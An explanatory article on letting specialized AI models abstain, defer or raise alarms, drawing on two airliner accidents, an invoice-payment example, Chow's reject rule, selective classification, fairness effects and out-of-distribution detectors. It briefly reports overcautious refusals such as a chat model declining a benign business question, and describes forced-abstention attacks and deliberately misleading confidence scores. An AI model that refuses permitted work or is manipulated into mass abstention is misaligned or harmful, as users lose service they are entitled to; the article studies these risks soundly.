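# Should Specialized AI Models Be Able to Abstain or Raise Alarms on Suspicious Inputs?

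## Specialized models and what they can do besides answer

A specialized model is an AI model trained or adapted for one task and deployed as a component of a larger system. Banks use such models to score loan applications, factories use them to estimate how worn a machine is, and laboratories use them to design proteins. Many of them return an ordinary answer to every input, including inputs that are damaged, forged or unlike anything in their training data. Designers therefore have to decide whether a model should also be able to withhold its answer or warn someone. Engineers faced this decision long before machine learning, and two airline disasters involving conventional automation show how either choice can go wrong.

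### Two accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, rose too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor was off by 21 degrees. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used the trim switch to bring it back up, and MCAS could push again five seconds after they released the switch. All 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after the same kind of sensor failure, killing 157 people,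 according to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022).

In the Lion Air cockpit, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages reported that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. None of these warnings identified the faulty sensor. Boeing had designed a message for this fault, AOA DISAGREE, which was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But because of a software error, the message worked only on planes with an optional display, which Lion Air, like about four-fifths of airlines, had not bought.

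The message had also been missing the night before, when another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Their log entry listed the messages they had seen. The engineer in Jakarta worked from that entry, which led him to procedures that could not detect a miscalibrated sensor. He flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. KNKT concluded that AOA DISAGREE would have led maintenance to the right test.

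Air France flight 447 failed in the opposite way. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings were false for about a minute. The computers detected that the speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control system also dropped to a mode with fewer protections, "reacting as designed", as Flight Safety Foundation put it. Given the data, disconnecting was defensible. But the French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), describes how the disconnection surprised the two copilots while the captain was resting. No message clearly showed them that the computers had found inconsistent airspeeds, and neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. Within a minute the aircraft had left its safe flight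 envelope, and less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection it hit the sea with 228 people aboard.

Boeing's repair of the 737 MAX combines abstaining with an alert. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), new software compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software shuts off MCAS for the rest of the flight and displays this in the cockpit. The FAA accepted this design because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. A system that was always needed for safe flight would have to keep working after a single failure.

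### A model that pays invoices

Software can have the same problem, usually with no person there to step in. A large company might receive 100,000 invoices a day and use a model to compare each one with its purchase order and return either "pay" or "do not pay". For every "pay", a payment program would send the money automatically. This is a small pipeline, a chain of software in which one component's output becomes the next one's input or triggers an action. If the model is wrong about one invoice in a thousand, the company makes 100 wrong decisions a day.

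The simplest specialized model is a silent model, which returns an ordinary answer to every input and has no way to signal doubt. Given a blank page, a silent model whose only outputs are "pay" and "do not pay" still returns one of them. "Do not pay" is also an ordinary answer, because the supplier would take it to mean that the company does not owe the money.

A model with more freedom could respond in seven ways.

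| Response | The invoice | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Forty office chairs, matching the order | Returns "pay" |
| Answer with a flag | The same chairs, 3% over the agreed price | Returns "pay" with a mark of doubt; the money still goes out unless later software reads the mark |
| Abstain | A scan so faint that the total could be 1,400 or 7,400 | Returns neither output, because either would probably be wrong or unjustified |
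| Refuse | A clear, correct invoice from a firm under sanctions | Declines, because paying would do harm |
| Defer | A bill that turns on a disputed tax rule | Passes the case to a tax specialist, who decides |
| Raise an alarm | One of sixty new suppliers that gave the same bank account within an hour | Warns the fraud team, whether or not it also rules on the invoice |
| Halt | The latest of several hundred identical pages from a broken scanner | Stops processing all invoices until someone restarts it |

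Abstention and refusal look alike from outside because neither leads to a payment, but a model abstains because it would probably get the answer wrong and refuses even though it could get the answer right. Training can teach a model to do one without the other. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the research institute Ai2, classifies the ways a chat model can decline to comply, from flat refusal through admitting inability to adding a disclaimer, and reports tests of the leading models of the time. Many reliably turned down dangerous requests because their developers had trained them to. The same models often complied when a request rested on a false premise or lacked essential information, and even the strongest did so up to 30% of the time.

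Deferral specifies who decides next, whereas abstention alone leaves the case to the fallback, meaning whatever the pipeline does when the model doesn't answer. Deferral and alarm are both forms of escalation because they pass a case or a warning to someone with more authority. In these terms, the original MCAS answered without a flag, and the redesigned one halts and raises an alarm. The Air France autopilot halted and left the crew to fly the plane, with a warning that gave them little information about why it had halted.

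*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a fuller kind of pause for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. This "informed abstention" blocks the next action, identifies the missing condition and leads to a specific remedy: a question to the user, one limited check, or a handoff. If someone asks a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and for what reason. The pause also leaves a record. When an agent fills the gaps with guesses, there is usually no record to show later where it went wrong.

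### How closely humans are involved

A model can ask the user a question only if someone is there to answer. In some systems, a human approves every decision. At three minutes per invoice, approving 100,000 a day would take 5,000 hours of work, or 625 people on eight-hour shifts, so the company would save little by using a model. More often, the system acts on its own while a human watches and can step in, as pilots do with an autopilot. In the invoice pipeline, no human is involved when the model decides, and people find out about a bad payment from a complaint or an audit.

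Selective review, in which a person sees only some cases, falls between full approval and none. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this review different AI agents need. The agents audited medical records, and a policy determined which results to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, one needed review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At the invoice company's volume, a gap of that size would mean reviewing 9,600 more invoices a day.

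Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Both airliners had trained pilots at the controls, and the designers had counted on them. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an MCAS fault within three seconds, but KNKT found that the crews did not behave that way. BEA more broadly criticized the assumption that a crew could always control the aircraft first and diagnose the fault quickly, since a surprised crew may manage neither. For the repaired 737 MAX, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

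### The case for the ability

The argument for giving a specialized model some way to abstain or raise an alarm rests on five premises.

1. On some inputs an answer costs more than no answer.
2. It is possible to pick these inputs out.
3. What follows the abstention or alarm is better than the answer would have been.
4. The ability does more good than its exploitation does harm.
5. Developers can train the ability and check that it works.

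The conclusion depends on all five, so an opponent needs to refute only one. Whether each one holds depends on the model and the pipeline it is used in.

When a model checks invoices, abstaining on a suspicious one seems better than risking a wrong answer, because money sent to a fraudster may never come back, while an honest supplier can usually wait a day. How sure the model must be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with a delay. In other systems, abstaining can itself cause a disaster. This is why the regulator's approval of the revised MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, depended on whether the aircraft could fly safely without it.

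On Lion Air 610, bad input was simple to detect, at least in principle, because the two sensors' readings differed by 21 degrees. Comparing them could not show which sensor was wrong, but the disagreement was enough to justify switching MCAS off. A forged invoice that copies a real one in every field offers no such discrepancy. The medical audits suggest how much can depend on being able to pick out the bad cases. The two systems were right about equally often, so the difference in review load presumably came from how well the available signals identified their wrong answers.

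Air France 447 is a warning about premise 3. The computers detected the bad data, but what followed was worse than a few more seconds of steady flight would have been. Similarly, if held invoices go to a mailbox that nobody opens, the company has only replaced wrong payments with missing ones.

Premise 4 concerns people who learn what triggers the mechanism. Someone who discovers that faint scans cause a hold can send 20,000 of them. This attack, called forced abstention, makes a model abstain or escalate so often that the service fails.

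The history of the AOA DISAGREE message bears on the last premise. The requirements included the message, but neither Boeing nor the regulator noticed during development and certification that it did not work on most aircraft. Boeing found the error in 2017, months after deliveries began, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for 2020. A warning that rarely appears can be broken for a long time before anyone notices. Common tests also reward learned models for continuing rather than holding back. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite graders for web agents that give zero points for holding back, the same score as for leaking the user's credit card details.

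### The case for silence

A silent model is easier to predict because it has only two outputs, and engineers can test what the payment program does with each. Every downstream component must handle each extra response, and a component that receives an output its programmer didn't expect may crash or, worse, default to "pay". The Air France crew faced an extreme form of this problem when the aircraft changed how it responded to the controls just as their speed readings failed.

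False alarms are also a problem. If the invoice model wrongly flags 1% of legitimate invoices, the accounts department will get about 1,000 needless warnings a day, and its staff will soon stop reading them. On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA gives as one possible reason that brief earlier warnings could have seemed spurious. On Lion Air 610, the large number of alerts obscured the fault. *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, by the US accident investigators at NTSB, recommends standards for clearer and better-prioritized failure indications. Models that learn to decline can also decline too often. Ai2 gives the example of a chat model that rejects the question "How to break into the car detailing business?" An invoice model might similarly hold every bill from a pest-control firm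 because the bills list poison.

A model that can only answer also gives attackers fewer options. They can still try to fool it into a wrong answer, but they can't trigger a hold or an alarm.

The remaining argument is about responsibility. If a model can't raise warnings, the company decides which payments need review, writes the rule down and answers for it. Once the model decides when to warn, the company and the model's developer can each blame someone else for a missed warning. Even Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, who want agents to pause more, hold that policy, rather than a model's interpretation of the request, should determine which actions count as high-impact.

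### A silent model inside a monitor

A third position is that the model should not abstain or raise alarms itself, and that safeguards outside it should catch problems instead. The repaired 737 MAX has such safeguards in addition to the new MCAS. Its flight-control computers monitor one another and stop erroneous stabilizer commands, including those from MCAS. For the invoice model, a separate program could hold any first payment to a new bank account above a fixed sum. This is a tripwire, a preset condition that triggers a preset response. The company can read such a rule and change it without retraining anything.

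There is some evidence that outside enforcement works for AI agents, though it makes them less usable. In a preliminary test over 144 scenarios and seven model families, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that checks enforced while the agent ran blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorized tasks was 75 to 92%.

Moving the caution outside the model leaves most of the premises in place. A monitor that holds payments still needs somewhere to send them, and an attacker can flood it. This position differs from the first mainly on where detection should happen. A monitor that receives only "pay" cannot detect that the model assigned almost equal probability to 1,400 and 7,400 on a faint scan. One compromise is to have the model output a confidence score with every answer and the monitor act on it, though the model is then no longer strictly silent.

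## When abstaining costs less than answering

A confidence score helps only if someone sets the cutoff below which the pipeline withholds its answer. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best cutoff in 1957, in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow was designing machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks. Such a machine could guess at a smudged digit or reject it, and Chow wanted the choice with the lower average loss. His rule gives a way to test the premise that answering some inputs does more harm than abstaining.

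### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, c_w the cost of a wrong answer, and c_a the cost of abstaining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing.

If the model answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Abstaining costs c_a whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is therefore at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_a

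Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the rule:

answer only if p ≥ 1 − c_a / c_w

Only the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of an error matters, so doubling both doesn't change when the model should abstain. The total cost is the sum of the costs on individual inputs, so choosing the lower-cost option for each input minimizes the total. Chow's own version allows right answers to have a cost too. The threshold is then the cost of an error minus the cost of abstaining, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a right answer.

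In 1970 Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are correct, the share of inputs the machine rejects at each threshold determines how many errors it makes. Suppose 1,000 invoices a day each have a 5% to 6% chance of a wrong answer. Answering them should produce 50 to 60 errors. Adding up the expected errors for every such band of answered invoices gives an estimate of the total without anyone checking an invoice, though inaccurate probabilities will make that estimate inaccurate too.

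### How the fallback sets the threshold

Suppose a wrong decision by the invoice model costs the company 200 dollars on average. If a clerk handles withheld invoices for 10 dollars each and always gets them right, the threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95.

The company could instead send the cases the model abstains on to a second model, for 2 dollars each. If that model gets 8% of them wrong, its mistakes add an average of 0.08 × 200 = 16 dollars per case, so abstaining costs 18 dollars and the threshold falls to 0.91. The company could also hold the payment. If the supplier then stops a delivery that the factory needs, the hold might cost 250 dollars. The threshold would then be −0.25, and the model should never abstain because every probability is higher than that.

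| What happens to a withheld invoice | Cost of abstaining | Threshold | Best choice when p = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk decides | 10 | 0.95 | Abstain, since answering costs 14 |
| A second model decides | 18 | 0.91 | Answer |
| The payment waits and a delivery stops | 250 | −0.25 | Answer |

Whether a model should abstain on an invoice depends on what the pipeline does with withheld cases, as well as on the model's confidence. A vendor that builds a fixed confidence threshold into its model is guessing how the buyer will handle those cases.

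The 250-dollar hold violates the assumption in Chow's paper that a rejection costs less than an error. With only two possible outputs, abstaining must cost even less to be worthwhile, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time and answering therefore costs at most 100 dollars on average. Research on two-way classifiers therefore assumes that abstaining costs less than half as much as an error, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes.

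The 8% in the second example has to be the second model's error rate on the invoices that the first one withholds, and both models may well misread the same faint scans. If the second model is wrong on 20% of those invoices, abstaining costs 2 + 40 = 42 dollars and the threshold drops to 0.79.

Some errors are also worse than others. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. For the invoice model, suppose that wrongly paying costs 200 dollars, wrongly refusing to pay costs 30, and sending the invoice to the clerk still costs 10. The model should then return "pay" when the invoice is at least 95% likely to be valid, return "do not pay" when it is at most 33% likely, and send the rest to the clerk. The cost of abstaining can vary as well, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input. A supplier whose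 contract has a late-payment penalty would get a lower threshold for payment than one that can wait.

Chow's rule only needs each estimated probability to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example that, with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to invoices it gets right only 90% of the time will answer them all at an average cost of 20 dollars, twice the clerk's price. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

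### Coverage and selective risk

Sometimes nobody can put the two costs on one scale. An error may cost lives while a rejection costs staff time. Designers can then set targets for two other quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

selective risk = wrong answers given / all answers given

Suppose 90,000 of the day's 100,000 invoices are clear and the model gets 0.1% of them wrong, while the other 10,000 are faint and it gets 8% of them wrong. If it answers everything, it makes 90 + 800 = 890 errors, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 0.89%. If it withholds answers on the faint ones, coverage falls to 90% and selective risk to 0.1%. The risk-coverage curve, usually credited to a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, plots selective risk at every level of coverage. Either number can be misleading on its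 own, since a model that answers only one easy invoice a day may make no errors.

The goal can be to minimize total cost, to maximize coverage for a given selective risk, or to minimize selective risk for a given coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. The model ranks inputs by how likely it is to be wrong, answers those below a cutoff and abstains on those above it, sometimes choosing at random for inputs exactly at the cutoff. A coverage target suits a company whose staff can review only a limited number of cases. If the clerks can check 2,000 invoices a day, the model should send them the 2,000 on which it is most likely to be wrong.

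The three goals can lead to quite different thresholds. With a target of 1% selective risk, the invoice model may answer everything, because the clear invoices bring its overall error rate down to 0.89%. But each faint invoice costs 16 dollars to answer and only 10 to send to the clerk, so the company would lose 60,000 dollars a day by answering the faint ones. A company that can estimate its costs should therefore use them to set the threshold, even if it also reports the average error rate.

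### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

If the company picks the cutoff that would have given 1% errors on last month's invoices, next month's rate could be higher, because the cutoff may have suited that sample by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that allows for this. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate, a small permitted chance of failure called δ, and a sample of cases with known answers.

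1. Sort the sample by confidence score.
2. Take a cutoff in the middle and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. This is the rate at which so few errors would turn up with a probability of only δ, divided by the number of cutoffs that the search will try.
4. If this rate is below the target, lower the cutoff so that the model answers more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

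A sample of 5,000 cases takes 13 rounds. The method works with any classifier and needs no retraining, but a strict guarantee requires many known answers. With a single cutoff fixed in advance and δ at one in a thousand, the company would need about 6,900 answered invoices, all correct, to guarantee an error rate below 0.1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers, using the network's largest output value as the confidence score and a δ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the network was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it answered only 21% of the images with a 2% target. The measured error rate stayed below the guaranteed limit in every test they reported.

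The guarantee assumes that the sample and all later inputs come independently from the same distribution. Suppliers who change their invoice templates break this assumption, and so do fraudsters who study which forgeries get through. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all answered inputs, so the rate for one supplier's invoices can be far higher. It doesn't ensure any minimum coverage either, so if the confidence score is poor, the model may have to abstain on nearly every input to reach the target error rate.

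The method can be useful in financial trading, where abstaining costs little. Chalkidis and Savani (2021), in *Trading via Selective Classification*, trained models to predict whether the prices of five metals futures would rise or fall over the next half hour. When a model abstained, the trading strategy took no position, so it lost nothing except a possible profit. In simulations on past prices, the abstaining models earned better returns for the risk taken than those that always traded. Several stayed profitable even when the simulated trades went through at slightly worse prices than expected. But markets change over the years, which can easily break the assumption behind the method's guarantee, so the case for using it here rests on the simulations.

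### The selective classification gap

With a perfect ranking, the CIFAR-100 network could have answered far more than 21% of the images without error. When Geifman and El-Yaniv let it answer 88% of them, 24% of its answers were wrong, so it was right on about 67% of all the images, which a perfect ranking would have put first.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this shortfall by comparing the real model with an oracle that uses the same classifier but accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a fraction *a* of all inputs, the oracle is 100% accurate up to coverage *a*. At any higher coverage *c*, it must also accept wrong answers, so its accuracy falls to *a*/*c*. The selective classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the real model's at the same coverage. At 60% coverage,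 the CIFAR-100 network got 9.4% of its answers wrong and the oracle would have got none wrong, so the gap was 9.4 percentage points.

They then bound the gap by a sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | In the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | How often even the best possible rule would be wrong on the answered inputs | A scan fits 1,400 and 7,400 equally well |
| Approximation error | How far the model falls short of that best rule on the answered inputs | The model is too simple to handle invoices in several currencies |
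| Ranking error | The model's accuracy on the best choice of inputs to answer, minus its accuracy on those it actually answers, at equal coverage | The model answers faint scans and withholds clear ones |
| Statistical noise | The uncertainty from a finite test, a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n) for n test cases | A check of 500 invoices gives a rougher figure than one of 50,000 |
| Optimization error and distribution shift | Losses from imperfect training, and from inputs that differ from the training data | Suppliers switch to a new template |

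The terms can overlap, so their sum may be larger than the gap. The formula printed for approximation error is also flawed because, for a model with labels 0 and 1, it gives zero whenever the model returns 1, even when that answer is wrong. The description in words is a better guide.

Quadrupling the number of test cases halves the statistical noise, and a larger model can reduce approximation error. No model can remove Bayes noise from a given scan, though a better scanner might.

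A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have ranking error. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so 95% of the answers it gives at 0.95 confidence are correct. Two perfectly calibrated invoice models could each be right 95% of the time, even though one reports 0.95 on every invoice and the other reports 0.99 on 90,000 invoices and 0.59 on the remaining 10,000.

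When the clerk costs 10 dollars per invoice, the threshold is 0.95. The model with the constant score gives the company no way to choose which invoices to send to the clerk. Answering everything produces 5,000 errors and costs a million dollars a day, the same as sending everything to the clerk. The other model answers its 90,000 confident cases, makes 900 errors costing 180,000 dollars, and sends the rest to the clerk for 100,000 dollars. Its total is 280,000 dollars a day, although both models are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated.

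Engineers often calibrate a finished model by adjusting its scores. Many of these adjustments preserve the order of the scores, for instance by turning every 0.99 into 0.95 and every 0.90 into 0.80. The model then answers the same inputs as before at any given coverage, so the gap does not change and a misranked invoice stays misranked. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with a fixed number, because it puts the threshold in the right place among the scores.

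Rabanser and Papernot's experiments fit this account. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and applied temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant. This improved calibration markedly but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks shrank the gap the most, because their disagreements changed the ranking. To test for remaining ranking error, the researchers suggest training another model to predict which answers will be wrong. If it predicts errors better than the original confidence scores do, those scores omit information that could improve the ranking.

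The gap also grew when the inputs changed. In one test, models for detecting cancer in tissue images were given images from a different hospital, and abstaining no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such systems also need safeguards that detect the shift. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) shows that someone can also deliberately make the scores misleading to deny service while accuracy stays high.

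Most of this evidence comes from image benchmarks and artificial data, and the theory gives every error the same weight. Rabanser and Papernot leave unequal weighting to later work, although errors normally differ in severity for a model that approves payments.

### Unequal effects on groups

An abstention threshold that lowers the average error rate can leave some groups no better off. Erik Jones and colleagues showed this in their 2021 paper *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, summarized on the Stanford AI Lab blog. In one of their examples, a model diagnoses fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so the model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then confidently misses untreated patients, who have the fluid but no drain. Abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy but barely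 helped this group.

Jones and colleagues tested five datasets in which models tend to pick up such misleading cues. As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five. The results for the group with the lowest accuracy were much worse:

- On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair color, accuracy for this group fell.
- On Waterbirds (types of bird), CivilComments (toxic comments) and a modified set of chest X-rays, it sometimes fell and never gained more than 10 percentage points, except at coverage so low that the figures were unreliable.
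- On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose slowly but stayed under 80% until coverage was very low.

Abstaining can raise or lower a model's accuracy on a group, depending on how accurate it was before abstaining. Suppose a model is right on 40 of a group's 100 cases. It is confident in 35 of its 100 answers, but only 10 of those are right. If it abstains on the other 65 cases, its accuracy on the ones it still answers is 29%, down from 40%. Jones and colleagues prove that for many common distributions of confidence, including the bell curve, raising the confidence required to answer steadily improves accuracy for a group that starts at 50% or more and steadily worsens it for a group that starts lower.

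They made the test demanding by choosing datasets for their misleading cues and strengthening the link between drains and fluid in the X-ray set. A broader benchmark, *FairlyUncertain* (2024), found that abstaining clearly lowered error rates but had no consistent effect on two standard measures of fairness, which compare error rates and favorable decisions across groups. Its effects on these measures resembled those of abstaining at random. Abstention therefore does not always widen the gaps between groups, but the risk is worth checking for in each system.

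Training can reduce the risk. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped groups at roughly the same rate when the underlying model was equally accurate on all of them. Their training method minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst, so developers must know the relevant groups in advance and label every training example by group. Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, instead require that when a model represents two people the same way, knowing their groups does not help predict the right answer. They prove that under this condition abstention improves performance for every group, and they demonstrate a training method based on it on four datasets, including CelebA and chest X-rays.

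A model may also abstain more often for some groups than for others. Uncertainty tends to be highest for groups with little training data, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can then amplify existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that, for uncertain cases in small subgroups, the model choose predictions consistent with the larger groups they belong to, and abstain only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. The same paper cites work showing that a classifier forced to decide every case cannot always meet certain fairness criteria, so never abstaining can also be unfair.

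For the invoice company, such a disparity could easily go unnoticed. If the model withholds 4% of the 95,000 invoices from established suppliers and 40% of the 5,000 from small new ones, overall coverage is still 94.2%. The clerk costs the company 10 dollars per invoice, but the wait might cost a small supplier another 30. If the company counts that loss too, abstaining costs 40 dollars and the threshold for these suppliers falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The suppliers would wait less often, but the model would make more mistakes on their invoices. Better training data from small suppliers could reduce both the delays and the mistakes.

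## Telling unfamiliar inputs from difficult ones

A confidence threshold only helps if the model is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong. The invoice model is usually less confident on a faint scan, but it may stay confident on a job application sent to the invoice address by mistake, because it was trained to tell bills the company owes from bills it doesn't, and that training didn't cover job applications. A pipeline's ability to pick out inputs it shouldn't answer therefore depends on what is wrong with them, even when nobody is trying to deceive the model.

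| Kind of input | Invoice example | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A scan whose total could be 1,400 or 7,400 | Abstain, or get a better scan |
| Rare but valid | A correct bill for the company's only helicopter charter in ten years | Answer, if the model can read it |
| Outside the task | A job application | Abstain, since neither "pay" nor "do not pay" applies |
| From a drifted world | An ordinary bill in an electronic format that a new law requires | Answer if the model still can, and tell the engineers that the inputs have changed |

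Researchers call it out-of-distribution detection when a system spots inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as the job application or the bill in the new format. The helicopter bill is uncommon but comes from the same source as the other invoices. A single page often can't show which kind of input it is, because the first bill in the new format looks like a one-off. The change is clear after a few hundred, so a monitor that compares this week's invoices with last month's can detect a drift that checks on individual invoices would miss.

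### Scores from the model's outputs

A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. If f_c(x) is the logit of answer c on input x, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c | x) = e^f_c(x) / Σ_i e^f_i(x)

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability, takes the largest of these and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x)

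This is the ordinary confidence score used for a new purpose. It measures how far one answer is ahead of the others.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and ignores their overall size. Suppose the logits for "pay" and "do not pay" are 10 and 4 on a normal invoice, and 3 and −3 on the job application. The gap is 6 both times, so the model reports a confidence of 0.998 both times. The energy score retains the size:

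E(x) = −log Σ_i e^f_i(x)

The energy is about −10 for the invoice and −3 for the job application, and higher energy means a less familiar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed this score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* because training lowers the energy of the training examples. They give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. The network's confidence was 1.0 on a picture like those in its training set and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

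They then set each detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures and tested it on six collections of unfamiliar ones. On average, the softmax score accepted 51% of the unfamiliar pictures and energy accepted 33%. The two were closer on AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Energy averaged 0.92 and softmax 0.91, and softmax did better on two of the six collections.

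### Distance from the training data

Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers e(x) that represents the input just before the final step. The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the average features μ_c of each class:

d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by it scales differences relative to that normal variation. For uncorrelated features, a difference of 10 adds 1 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 10, and 100 if its standard deviation is 1. The formula assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cluster.

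Nearest-neighbor distance drops that assumption and measures how far away the k-th closest training example is:

d_k(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x_(k))‖

If a supplier's 30 oddly laid-out invoices form their own small cluster, the supplier's next invoice may be far from every class average by Mahalanobis distance. Its nearest-neighbor distance will be small with k = 5 but large with k = 50, because the cluster has only 30 invoices. The helicopter bill has no close neighbors at any k, so either detector may flag it even though nothing is wrong with it.

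### A cutoff with a false-alarm guarantee

None of these scores has a natural cutoff. Conformal methods supply one by comparing the new input with a calibration set of n familiar examples that played no part in building the detector. Let a(x) be any score that is higher for stranger inputs. The conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples scoring at least a(x)) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration invoices are at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A familiar invoice is equally likely to land anywhere in the combined ranking of 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten strangest. In general, for a familiar input and any threshold t,

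P(p(x) ≤ t) ≤ t

A system that flags every invoice with a p-value of 0.01 or less will therefore flag at most 1% of familiar invoices on average. This guarantee holds for any model and any score, but it covers only false alarms. Random scores would satisfy it too, and would catch only about 1% of the job applications.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected, and the company has only one, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 999 calibration invoices and a threshold of 0.01, the true false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of lying between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%. An unlucky company could get 1,700 false alarms a day instead of 1,000 until it replaces its calibration set. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that, with a probability chosen in advance,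 are valid for the particular set a company has. Using them sometimes lowers the chance of catching real outliers.

Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values dependent on each other, which matters when testing whether a whole batch contains anything strange. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that its nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would actually be 20.5% for large batches three times the size of the calibration set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains other procedures that tolerate this dependence and limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged cases. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share in the actual batch, which can be well above the expected share.

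### A detector for specialized language models

A specialized language model writes text instead of choosing among a few labels, so it needs a different score. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring how many neurons can be disabled before the model's answer changes. They hypothesize that a model stores knowledge of its own field more redundantly than other knowledge, so its answers within that field should withstand the loss of more neurons. The method has four steps.

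1. Record the model's answer and list the 30 most active neurons in one layer.
2. Switch off five of them and ask again. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, judges whether the new answer means the same as the old one. If it does, switch off five more, and continue until the meaning changes.
3. Take the fraction of the layer's neurons that were off at that point. The lower it is, the stranger the query. Convert this into a conformal p-value using calibration queries from the model's own field.
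4. Do the same for two other layers, average the three p-values and double the result.

The doubling preserves the false-alarm guarantee no matter how the layers depend on one another. It also makes the test flag fewer inputs. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 give a merged value of 0.06, which is too high to flag the input at a cutoff of 0.05.

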